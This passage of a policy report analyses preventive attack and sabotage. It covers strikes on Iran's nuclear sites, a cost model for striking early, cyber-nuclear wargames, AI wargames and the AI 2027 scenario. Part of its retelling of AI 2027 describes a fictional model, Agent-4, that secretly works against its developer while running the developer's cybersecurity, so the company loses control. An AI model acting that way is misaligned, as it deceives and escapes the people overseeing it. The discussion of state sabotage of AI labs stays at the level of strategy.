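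Diplomacy removed more centrifuges than Stuxnet did. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of the centrifuges at Natanz and to dilute or sell most of its enriched uranium, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. The deal also stopped enrichment at Fordow, Iran's other underground plant, and let inspectors check the results every day. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned its limits.

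### The zone of immunity

Israel's fears about Fordow led it to argue for striking early. Iran had built the plant inside a mountain near Qom, an estimated 80 metres underground. In 2011 and 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity". In his memoir, excerpted in Tablet, he defines this as the point at which an Israeli attack would do too little damage, and cause too little delay, to be worth its risks. Barak told CNN in late 2011 that in probably "three quarters" of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about the programme. He was worried about Iran spreading its work over many more sites, as well as about the depth of any one site, according to The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*.

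RUSI's *What is the zone of immunity?* notes that discussions of the zone mixed three developments: stronger protection at Fordow, a growing stock of enriched uranium, and more centrifuges. Only stronger protection directly made an attack harder. The extra uranium and centrifuges brought Iran closer to a bomb, which is a separate deadline. In 2012 Iran turned 38% of its most highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel, and Barak said this allowed Israel to consider putting off the "moment of truth" by eight to ten months. A columnist in The Jewish Press (2012) objected that Iran was still fortifying its sites and therefore still approaching the zone, even if it was getting no closer to a bomb.

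The deadline was later for the United States than for Israel because American bombs were heavier, though RUSI thought that even the most powerful of them might not damage targets 80 metres down. Washington also feared that an Israeli attack would start a regional war, as *Restraining an Ally* (2018) recounts.

Barak said that Israel planned strikes three times from 2010 to 2012 and dropped them each time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015). By his account, the army chief doubted in 2010 that his forces were ready, two ministers had second thoughts in 2011, and the 2012 date clashed with a joint exercise with American forces. The closing window gave Barak a reason to attack, but it did not persuade his colleagues. Israel may also have made its public threats partly to push other countries into tougher sanctions.

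The Council on Foreign Relations argued that an Israeli attack on these terms would hit an ability that might one day produce a weapon, rather than a weapons programme. Barak replied that Iran's leader would avoid ordering a bomb until his facilities were out of reach. If he was right, it would be too late to attack by the time Israel had proof.

### The strikes of 2025 and what is known of their effect

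Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, thirteen years after Barak's deadline. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* explains that Israel hit nuclear sites and scientists but had no bombs that could reach Fordow, the plant under the mountain, so the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Barak had been right to fear that Israel could not destroy Fordow on its own, but wrong to say that nobody would be able to act.

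Early damage estimates varied widely. Trump said the programme was "obliterated", and Israel claimed to have set it back by many years. In an early, low-confidence assessment, the Pentagon put the delay at only a few months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. In September 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, leaving no identifiable way to make weapons-grade uranium at the plants they hit (Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025)).

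The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and again hit nuclear sites. By November, more was known about the state of the buildings than about the uranium. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

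Nobody outside Iran can account for about 440 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60% before the strikes, which would be enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks that 265 to 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan, with the rest at Fordow and Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Iran stores most of the uranium in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

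The strikes also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 they could visit only the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium from peaceful use, although this does not show that it has. The agency also does not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). The attackers had inspectors' reports to guide them in 2025, but they now know less about what remains.

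### Whether the closing window set the date

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared its new plant. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning. A state that feared its rival was moving more work underground would have had a reason to act then.

But Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered the operation in November 2024, long before the declaration. Israel had recently destroyed much of Iran's air defence and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, which gave it an unusually good opportunity that would fade as both recovered. Iran's stock of 60% uranium was also growing, and American support, which had been lacking in 2012, was now possible. Fear of losing the chance to attack probably influenced the decision, but that fear came at least as much from Israel's temporary advantage as from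 Iran's digging. Israel did not strike in 2012, which also suggests that such fear is not enough by itself to cause an attack.

### When striking early beats waiting

A simple calculation shows what a government gains and risks by attacking early. Let *r* be the probability that the rival's programme proves dangerous, *L* the loss if it then succeeds, and *K* the loss from attacking, including any retaliation. An attack stops the programme with probability *q* if made now and *q'* if made later. A government that waits learns whether the programme is dangerous and can still attack if it is.

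A government that strikes now pays *K* in every case, and suffers the loss if the programme is dangerous and the attack fails:

K + r(1 − q)L

A government that waits pays only if the programme proves dangerous, but then has a smaller chance of stopping it:

r[K + (1 − q')L]

This assumes that a late attack would still be worth making, which is true if *q'L* is at least *K*. Comparing the two costs, striking now is cheaper if

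rL(q − q') > K(1 − r).

The left side is the extra loss that early action prevents, and the right side is the expected loss from attacking a programme that would have turned out harmless.

Suppose *r* = 0.3, *L* = 100 and *q'* = 0.2. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for Iran or for AI. If the attacker believes that *q* = 0.7 and *K* = 10, striking now looks like the better choice. The table shows what happens if either belief is wrong:

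| True situation | Expected cost of striking now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As the attacker believes: *q* = 0.7, *K* = 10 | 19 | 27 |
| The rival is better protected: *q* = 0.3, *K* = 10 | 31 | 27 |
| The attacker is exposed to retaliation: *q* = 0.7, *K* = 30 | 39 | 30 |
| Both: *q* = 0.3, *K* = 30 | 51 | 30 |

When *K* is 30, a late attack is not worth making, because it would prevent a loss of only 20 on average. The government that waits therefore accepts a 30% chance of losing 100.

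A government that wrongly thinks its rival's labs are open to attack overestimates *q*. If it also wrongly thinks its own labs are secure, it underestimates *K*, because it does not expect retaliation to hurt. Both errors make attacking look better, so it may launch the attack expecting a loss of 19 when the loss is 51.

Improving security can also trigger an attack. If the attacker would still have a 50% chance of success later, it would lose 18 by waiting and 19 by striking now, so it would wait. If it learns that the rival is about to harden its sites, cutting that chance to 20%, it would lose less by striking now. Barak made this argument about Fordow. A government that plans to strengthen its labs therefore has a reason to do it quickly and quietly.

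The calculation assumes that waiting reveals the truth in time, which Barak denied. If it does not, the attacker would have to strike late without knowing the truth, and the loss from waiting would be 30 instead of 27 in the first case. The calculation also treats an attack as a complete success or a complete failure, but the attacks on Iran destroyed machines and left uranium and expertise behind. Finally, it treats *r* as fixed, although Iran's move to 60% enrichment after the 2021 blackout suggests that sabotage can make a programme more dangerous. Changing any of these assumptions could reverse the result, so the model is more useful for showing which beliefs matter than for deciding whether to attack.

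### What would be different with AI labs

Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States has them and Israel almost certainly does. Some writers on AI have proposed open strikes on data centres. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, *K* for such a strike between them could include nuclear war and would be much larger than anything Israel faced.

Iran could retaliate by hacking banks and firing missiles, but it could not set back its attackers' nuclear forces. China or the United States could answer sabotage of an AI training run by sabotaging one in return. If each learned that the other was improving its security, both might also think they would soon lose their chance to attack. In 2012 Israel had a much stronger ally urging restraint, but neither China nor the United States has such an ally.

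Software is also harder to destroy than centrifuges. A lab can keep copies of its model weights in several places, and a copy fits on a few drives, so bombing the data centre that trained a model may not remove the model. Even Iran's uranium, which is scarce, takes years to produce and cannot be copied, appears to have survived two bombing campaigns. Chips are more like centrifuges. An attack that destroyed them might still slow a rival, which would have to replace them before training a larger model.

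Finally, attackers would find it harder to know whether they had succeeded against an AI lab. At Natanz, IAEA cameras recorded the broken machines and IAEA reports gave the number of cascades, yet experts still disagree about what Stuxnet achieved. No inspectors count failed training runs at AI labs. A government that sabotaged a rival's lab might wrongly conclude that it had worked, and might not discover its mistake until the rival released its next model.

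## Wargames with hidden cyber weapons and weaknesses

Historians can seldom find out what leaders believed about their own defences and a rival's when they chose between attacking and waiting. Wargame organisers can decide what players believe and then watch what they do. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) told some teams that they could disable a rival's nuclear command network and that the rival could not do the same to them, which is very close to the pair of beliefs this report examines.

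The wargame by Schneider and colleagues was about nuclear weapons, not AI labs. A nuclear command network carries warnings to a country's leaders and launch orders to its forces, so a state that lost it might be unable to retaliate. In 1987 Ashton Carter, later the American defence secretary, warned that the superpowers could come to fear this weakness so much that they would "take seriously the need to strike first". Other scholars expect the reverse, because leaders who are unsure what a cyber weapon can do have a reason to be careful. Still others think the main danger is that leaders will attack because they are too sure of a new weapon. Schneider and colleagues designed their game to test these competing views.

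### How the game worked

Between May 2018 and May 2020, 580 people played in 115 teams, mostly at universities, military colleges and an American nuclear weapons laboratory, with the final games held online. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal forces, including nuclear weapons. The teams faced two crises in about three hours. In the uprising crisis, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State and declares the region its own. In the invasion crisis, Other State's army invades and its nuclear forces mobilise, and the players learn that Other State is considering using nuclear weapons first.

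The organisers randomly gave each team intelligence about an exploit, a weakness, both or neither. The exploit was a way to attack the rival's nuclear command network through a flaw in it, and the weakness was a flaw in the team's own network that the rival could attack in the same way. The organisers described the two in nearly the same words. Either attack would probably succeed, stop launches for an unknown length of time and be fairly covert. Nobody knew how long access to the rival's network would last, or how to fix the weakness.

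Schneider and colleagues admit that a real exploit would probably be weaker than the one in their wargame, unless the target network had very few backups. They deliberately chose an extreme case. If even that weapon had not affected the players' decisions, the researchers could have concluded that cyber weapons matter little in a crisis. The results therefore show how people behave with a near-perfect weapon, which few real leaders will have.

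Each team wrote a plan, choosing from a list of sixteen actions that included diplomacy, air attack and nuclear attack. Each player then answered a survey about the reasons for the plan. Nobody played Other State or judged whether a plan had worked.

### What the teams did

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives the size of each group as well as the percentages:

| What the organisers told the team | Teams (uprising, invasion) | Nuclear alert in the uprising | Used the exploit in the uprising | Used the exploit in the invasion | Used nuclear weapons in the invasion |
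|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has an exploit and no weakness | 27, 24 | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| It has an exploit and a weakness | 30, 26 | 38% | About half that share | 92% | 11% |
| It has a weakness and no exploit | 30, 23 | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0 |
| It has neither | 28, 24 | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0 |

In the uprising crisis, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and none used nuclear weapons. After the invasion, 85% of teams planned air attacks and 81% put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9%, or about eight teams, planned a nuclear attack. All of them had an exploit. If exploits had made no difference, the chance that all eight would have one is about 0.4%.

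Fear of their own weakness did not push teams into striking first. None of the 23 teams that had only a weakness used nuclear weapons, and they were also the least likely to go on nuclear alert after the invasion. In those teams, 60% of the players in the uprising crisis and 48% in the invasion crisis thought the weakness had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Several said they doubted their weapons would launch. The experiment suggests that this fear seldom leads to a nuclear first strike, but 23 teams are too few to show that the risk is negligible. If each such team had a one in ten chance of launching, there would still be about a 9% chance that none of the 23 did.

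Weakness also led many teams to try to preserve their ability to retaliate by letting junior commanders launch on their own authority, or by automating the launch. One cabinet gave lower-level commanders that authority in case of a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell Other State that it had. Schneider and colleagues worry that such steps make an accidental nuclear war more likely. A government that feared for its AI labs might similarly let security software or junior officers hit back at an intruder without asking for approval. That would be especially risky because the intruder might only be a spy.

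The exploit made teams bolder. In the invasion crisis, 43 teams wrote that they would try to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on the cyber attack alone, 19 combined it with other means, such as air strikes, and only four planned no cyber attack. Players liked the exploit partly because they considered it covert and less escalatory than bombing. Some also reasoned that if the cyber attack could disable the rival's weapons only temporarily, they should bomb them during that time.

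### Trust in the weapon, doubt about the weakness

The organisers described intelligence about an exploit and about a weakness in almost the same hedged language, but the players treated the two differently. They tended to assume that the exploit would work. Yet many teams with a weakness planned to patch it, or to show the rival that their network could withstand an attack, even though they had been told that they didn't know where the flaw was or how to repair it.

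A little over 30% of the teams that had no exploit, about 14 or 15 cabinets, still wrote one into their invasion plans, often as the main element. They assumed they could break into a rival's most important network, with no intelligence to suggest it. These plans surprised the researchers but fit earlier work. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments and studies of public statements in which people overestimate cyber capabilities and underestimate their own vulnerability.

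So the game offers some evidence that two rivals could each think themselves secure and the other vulnerable without any failure of intelligence. Two cabinets with identical information might both conclude that their own attack would succeed and that they could deal with the other's. The evidence is better for the belief that the rival is vulnerable than for the belief that one's own side is secure. A team that knows it has a weakness has little to do except try to fix it, so its plan to patch the flaw doesn't show that it thinks itself secure.

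### What belief in one's own security changed

A government in paired confidence believes, as the exploit-only teams did, that it can break into its rival's systems and that its rival can't break into its own. The teams with both an exploit and a weakness had the same weapon but knew that their rival had one too. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of believing oneself secure.

In the uprising crisis, teams that had only an exploit attacked the rival's command network about twice as often as teams that also had a weakness (roughly 12 teams compared with six or seven). Nearly a quarter of the players in the teams with both said the weakness had restrained their own use of cyber attacks. Stuxnet gave little evidence that leaders approve sabotage more easily when they think their own side is safe, but these results support the idea.

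After the invasion the difference disappeared. Teams with both an exploit and a weakness attacked the network slightly more often than exploit-only teams, 92% against 82%. Some attacked out of fear. One cabinet wrote that it had to assume the rival was already inside its command network, and would attack the rival's network to "buy time". The exploit-only teams used nuclear weapons more often, about five teams against three, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

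In the wargame, fear of their own weakness did not lead teams to start a pre-emptive nuclear war, but it did encourage some to launch a pre-emptive cyber attack. For AI labs, a cyber attack is the escalation at issue, so Schelling's spiral of fear remains a plausible danger once two governments each know that their own labs are exposed. An accurate view of their own security made teams more careful in a moderate crisis but gave them a reason to act quickly in a severe one.

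The game probably exaggerates how far a way into a rival's AI lab would encourage open attacks. The exploit in the game could disarm the rival for a time, so a team that used it could hope to escape retaliation, whereas sabotaging a training run would leave the rival's missiles and hackers as dangerous as before. The game may be a better guide to whether a state would attempt such sabotage in the first place. Players chose the exploit partly because it seemed quiet and mild compared with bombing, and spoiling a rival's training run would seem even milder than blinding its nuclear command.

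Schneider and colleagues suggest that, because uncertainty restrained the players, defenders could use more backups and fewer central hubs to make an attacker doubt that its exploit would work. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* similarly argues that highly centralised networks can create reasons for deliberate nuclear escalation. A lab that trains its best model in one data centre is centralised in this sense. Spreading the work across sites, or keeping clean copies elsewhere, would reduce what a rival could expect to gain from sabotage, if the rival knew about it.

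### Overconfident players who attack

Schneider and colleagues gave their teams a reason to be confident, whereas Dominic Johnson and colleagues, in the earlier experiment *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), measured the confidence individual players already had. Players led imaginary countries in conflict with each other. On average they were too optimistic about how well they would do, and the most overconfident were more likely to attack without provocation. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Across the whole sample, players with more testosterone also expected more success, but this did not hold among men or women separately, so the hormone may not be the cause.

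The experiment by Johnson and colleagues is the closest laboratory parallel to Blainey's finding about optimism before wars. Unlike his evidence, it also covers those who kept the peace. But it did not assign confidence at random. Aggressive people may be both more confident and more inclined to attack, in which case lowering their confidence would not make them peaceful. The 2023 game is stronger on this point because it assigned the exploit at random. But the exploit gave a team a better weapon as well as more confidence, so some of its boldness was reasonable.

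### Games about AI

Several organisations now run games about competition over AI, but none has yet varied what players believe about the security of labs. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game whose teams play governments such as the United States and China, and other important actors in the race. Its developers noticed that governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically powerful system, and the developers have grown more worried about this over time. Their observation suggests that a state may attack preventively because it is losing, whatever it thinks of anyone's security, though "sometimes" gives no idea of how often.

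*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" games, in which players act as presidential advisers. They face a crisis that threatens American security or prosperity and also marks a stage on the way to far more powerful AI. A player acting as national security adviser leads the discussion of what the crisis means. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, with players as a committee of the president's top security officials. Girven, one of the organisers, has listed a scenario called Cyber Surprise among those whose results would follow.

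These exercises mainly produce advice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Such exercises help officials prepare for a crisis and can reveal options that nobody had thought of, but they provide little evidence about cause and effect. When every player advises the American president and every run starts from the same facts, the organisers cannot tell whether a different belief about American labs would have led to a different decision.

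The Washington think tank CSIS built a more adversarial game set in a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Members of two House committees played the American government on 21 July 2026, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Beijing was played by an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, which CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. According to CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), the exercise was closed to the public and dealt partly with what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

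Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight railways, and five involved AI, such as the software that schedules cargo. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans spread their tokens widely, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In the next two moves it attacked whatever the Americans had left exposed. It ended by attacking data, model inputs and approval procedures, which let it corrupt the information behind decisions while the systems kept running.

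Part of this result follows from the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that each side had 30 tokens. An attacker who put all 30 on one target would win it unless the defender had at least 28 there, so the defender would need 280 tokens to be sure of holding all ten targets. The attacker also moved after seeing the American defences. Almost any defender would look weak under these rules, and the members of Congress were very unlikely to conclude that their country was secure. Real defences work differently, because fixing one flaw can shut out any number of hackers who depend on it.

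Red Kraken illustrates one difficulty with hardening. In the CSIS account, every American choice about what to protect showed the attacker what the Americans had not protected. A government that visibly strengthens its most important lab may likewise direct a rival's attention to the lab's suppliers or to a competing lab. But the exercise was one run with one group of players, and its American side only defended, so it cannot show how leaders who felt confident would use a hidden weapon of their own. CSIS also has an interest in the format, because it recommends that Congress pay for more such games and work with think tanks like itself.

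### How far to trust players

More than half of the players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* had at least fifteen years of professional experience. About 15% called themselves experts on cyber issues and 16% on nuclear ones, and the online game included a former head of state. But 71% of the players were American, and none came from China or Russia. Using the results to predict how a Chinese cabinet would behave therefore requires assuming that it would act like a mostly American one.

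Because nobody dies in a game, players could be more reckless or more principled than real leaders. The players seemed to take it seriously. In an online version, 97.5% answered the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 73% of those who read the same material in a survey. Many also wrote that avoiding nuclear war was more important to them than almost anything else. When one player pushed for a nuclear attack, the rest of the cabinet overruled the player, who reported being impeached. Real advisers cannot remove a president that quickly, so a game among equals may understate what a single determined leader could do.

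The intelligence that players receive is artificial, which matters more when each side believes itself secure and its rival exposed. An organiser can truthfully tell a team that it has no weakness, but no intelligence chief can honestly promise that. The German naval staff came to trust Enigma through years of inquiries, which a three-hour game with a handout does not reproduce. Survey experiments on cyberattacks share this problem and have the further limitation that their respondents answer alone.

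The game also had no opponent. A team could plan a cyber attack without ever learning that it had failed, or that the other side had just done the same thing. The players partly made up for this by writing plans for how they would react to particular responses from Other State. But they never faced the moment when a confident government discovers its mistake, which may be the most dangerous one.

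### A game that would test paired confidence

A better test would put two live teams in each match, each governing a country with a leading AI lab and negotiating with the other over a dispute such as a blockade. Both labs would be open to attack in every match. In half of the matches, each team's intelligence briefing would describe its own lab as secure and the rival's as open. In the other half, the briefings would correctly describe both labs as open. The two sets of matches would differ only in whether the teams falsely believed their own labs were secure, so any difference in behaviour would come from that belief.

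The organisers would record how often teams ordered sabotage, how much they conceded in the talks and how many matches ended in open fighting. If confidence on both sides is dangerous, as theories of mutual optimism suggest, the misinformed teams should concede less and order more sabotage. Halfway through, every team would find unexplained code on a server that manages its training runs. This would surprise the misinformed teams much more than the others, so comparing their responses would show whether discovery is more dangerous for teams that had thought themselves safe.

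Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the false belief changed the rate of sabotage as much as it changed the use of the exploit in the uprising crisis, from about 22% to 45%. The organisers would need about 65 independent observations for each kind of briefing to meet the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The two teams in a match react to each other, so it is safest to count each match as one observation. The experiment would then need 130 matches and 260 teams, or about 1,300 people in teams of five, more than twice as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited.

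A further set of matches could test whether players form the false beliefs on their own. The organisers would give these teams raw reports instead of conclusions: a list of successful break-ins at the rival's lab, a search at home that found nothing, and some evidence of how many intruders such searches usually miss. Each player would bet real money on whether an intruder was inside the home lab. Bayes' rule gives the right odds, so the organisers could measure how overconfident the players were. They could also see whether discussion within a cabinet made the overconfidence worse, as it might if members were reluctant to dwell on bad news.

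The players would matter as much as the numbers. AI agents like Red Kraken could fill empty seats cheaply and help to find faults in the rules, but the results would then show how the agents behave, and human officials may behave differently. A convincing test would need people who have worked in the American and Chinese governments. Indian and Pakistani experts played the uprising crisis together in Bangkok in 2018, during an unofficial dialogue, so experts from rival nuclear powers will sometimes play the same game.

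## The AI 2027 scenario and the debate on preventive attack

Wargames show how players react to beliefs that an organiser gives them, whereas scenario writers must decide at each step how secure each side's labs are and what the leaders think about that. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, sets this out in unusual detail. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, month by month as they race towards superintelligence while their governments hack each other. Millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

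AI 2027 reflects what its writers found plausible in early 2025, and they deliberately built the scenario around hacking. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he expects AI to scare people with hacking before it scares them with bioterrorism, partly because AI systems are already improving especially fast at coding.

### The theft of the weights

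In the scenario, China's leader drops his suspicion of software companies in 2026 and commits the country to AI. The government starts to merge its AI companies' research and builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which soon receives more than 80% of China's new AI chips. DeepCent is still about six months behind, so Chinese intelligence plans to steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model.

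In AI 2027, OpenBrain's security is at level 3 of RAND's five, enough to stop criminal gangs but not a determined intelligence service. Chinese hackers think they could steal a model with help from spies inside the company, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that they may be unable to steal. Ehud Barak faced the same kind of deadline over Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, although he was planning air strikes. China waits, and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

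In AI 2027, China's leaders correctly judge that OpenBrain is open to one more attempt and that their own site needs heavy protection from American hackers. American officials know that OpenBrain's security is too weak, and the president adds security requirements to the company's defence contract, but they have less time than they think. Several of the 250 or so people who know what Agent-2 can do are already Chinese spies, many of them coerced, for example because they have family in China.

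One of OpenBrain's AI systems notices the unusual transfer and the company tells the White House, which the rest of the plot depends on. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the story, reports a poll of ten people at a security workshop who put the chance of the American government discovering such a theft within a month at about 47%. Dean raised the figure somewhat because he expected more government scrutiny by 2027. Had nobody noticed the theft, Washington might have gone on trusting OpenBrain's improved security while DeepCent ran a copy of OpenBrain's best model. That would have been paired confidence, with China right about both countries' security and the United States wrong about at least its own.

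### The American reply

The president responds by ordering cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By then 40% of China's AI computing power is in the development zone, which is air-gapped (not connected to outside networks). The cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage. DeepCent gets Agent-2 running, and both governments move military forces around Taiwan.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explain why the president expects the sabotage to work, but his order suggests that he underestimates DeepCent's defences. Agent-2 hacks almost as well as the best humans, and the Pentagon considers its ability to run in thousands of copies a critical advantage. These abilities may have misled him, since even an excellent hacker needs some way into an isolated network. The Chinese correctly believe that their site can withstand the attack, at least for now.

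In AI 2027, the president orders the sabotage in retaliation, just after learning that his own lab isn't secure. This fits the Stuxnet case better than it fits the idea that leaders approve sabotage because they underrate their own exposure. The military moves that follow get only part of a sentence, and they are harder to reconcile with the historical record, in which victims of hacking have usually reacted mildly. AI 2027 explains the moves by saying that both governments are starting to see AI as decisive. No past intrusion has tested how leaders behave when they believe that.

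### From sabotage to talk of air strikes

By May 2027 American officials are satisfied that OpenBrain's model weights are secure for now. The company has closed most of the fast connections out of its data centres, so a repeat of the first theft would take more than three months. The officials also know that OpenBrain's methods are still exposed, because an employee can pass on a good idea in conversation. One spy is still doing so, and wiretaps catch him only in August. The officials' view is fairly accurate, although one reader of a draft of the scenario thinks China would probably have stolen a later model as well, since developers have moved towards smaller models that are easier to copy.

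In August the White House concludes that a small lead in AI may become a large military one. It could take computing power from other American companies and give it to OpenBrain if America's lead is threatened. It also asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. China has reached similar conclusions from a weaker position, with 10% of the world's AI computing power to American companies' 70%. Some Chinese officials want to steal weights again, perhaps by infiltrating a data centre. Hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips. China also tries to start arms control talks, but American diplomats do not pursue them.

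In October, as American officials debate whether they can risk slowing down, they judge that sabotaging the Chinese project would probably take physical strikes. Better security at DeepCent has made hacking, a quieter way to delay the project, more difficult and left bombing as the main alternative.

In the ending where the race continues, the Americans never bomb China. In November China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president that there is no reason to stop while winning. Their worst security mistake is to let Agent-4, a model secretly working against the company, run OpenBrain's cybersecurity. OpenBrain has finally locked out Chinese spies, but it is losing control to its own system.

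### The forecast behind the story

Dean put numbers on each side's security and on how far sabotage would slow it down. He applied RAND's five levels separately to weights and to secrets, meaning recent research methods. His forecast runs as follows, with each pair of levels giving OpenBrain first:

| Date in the story | Security of weights | Security of secrets | Sabotage slows OpenBrain by | Sabotage slows DeepCent by |
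|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 0 | under 1% | under 1% |
| December 2026 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 1 | 1% | 2% |
| April 2027 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 2 | 2% | 3% |
| August 2027 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3% | 10% |
| December 2027 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 4 | 5% | 40% |

A footnote in the forecast describes the 10% for August as a slowdown that China inflicts on the United States, but the main text matches the table.

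In AI 2027, American sabotage of DeepCent becomes more damaging even as the security of DeepCent's model weights rises to the highest level, because the attackers improve faster. By December 2027, OpenBrain's best model can complete, half the time, hacking tasks that would take an expert team 200,000 hours, compared with 4,000 hours for DeepCent's best model. China's leaders would have good reason to think an isolated, heavily guarded site was secure, but they would still lose 40% of their research speed to sabotage. A government's belief that its lab is secure can therefore be accurate at first and wrong eight months later, even if nobody weakens the defences.

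The numbers are based on little evidence. The estimate of how much better at hacking the American models must be comes from a poll of ten people. In a larger poll, taken at a security workshop in November 2024, 78% of the 27 respondents expected a state to steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030, and 56% doubted that a leading project could reach level 5 within six months, even with top priority and a budget of over $100 billion. People who attend workshops on AI security are probably more worried than most. A member of the scenario's team has since said that they were quite unsure whether attack or defence would have the advantage, and that an advantage for attackers could change the story considerably.

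Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful about timing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series that helped popularise the idea of an AI race with China. He thought the labs' security was terrible and that only the American government could fix it, but his strategy assumed that the government would do so in time. An American lead would mean little if China could copy it, whereas a secure lead, he argued, would let the United States offer China a deal from a position of strength. In a passage on Chinese spies, *AI 2027* links to his chapter on lab security, but in its story the government's help arrives after the theft.

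### Is preventive war likely?

In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt states to start a war. They identify variables that shape the risk and use them to analyze three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one first.

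The trade-off in striking early, which the Iranian case illustrated, may explain why a state that already has AGI could be more inclined to attack, even though the state about to fall behind has more to fear. Before anyone has built AGI, a government would have to accept certain losses from an attack to prevent a danger that might never appear. A government that already has AGI knows what the technology can do. It may also expect its new capabilities to make an attack more likely to succeed and retaliation easier to withstand.

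Those expectations concern security at home and abroad, so they could easily be wrong. A state with a monopoly would have reason to think its rival's labs were open to attack, whether or not they were. In *AI 2027*, too, the country in the lead is the one that asks for a bombing plan, although in the ending where the race continues it has not used the plan by the end of 2027.

Leaders' views of AGI matter as well. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The same participants might have been more patient if they had thought of AGI as a gradual improvement. Participants don't face the consequences of their advice, so the exercises show how beliefs influence that advice, but not how far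 a president would go.

Vance has described the same pressure from inside an administration. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He was talking about slowing down rather than attacking, but a government that cannot risk stopping, and expects its rival not to stop, has fewer ways to reduce the danger without force.

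### The proposal to plan for strikes on China

Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official under President Obama, takes the possibility of an attack seriously in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is about to get it, one alone has it, or both have it.

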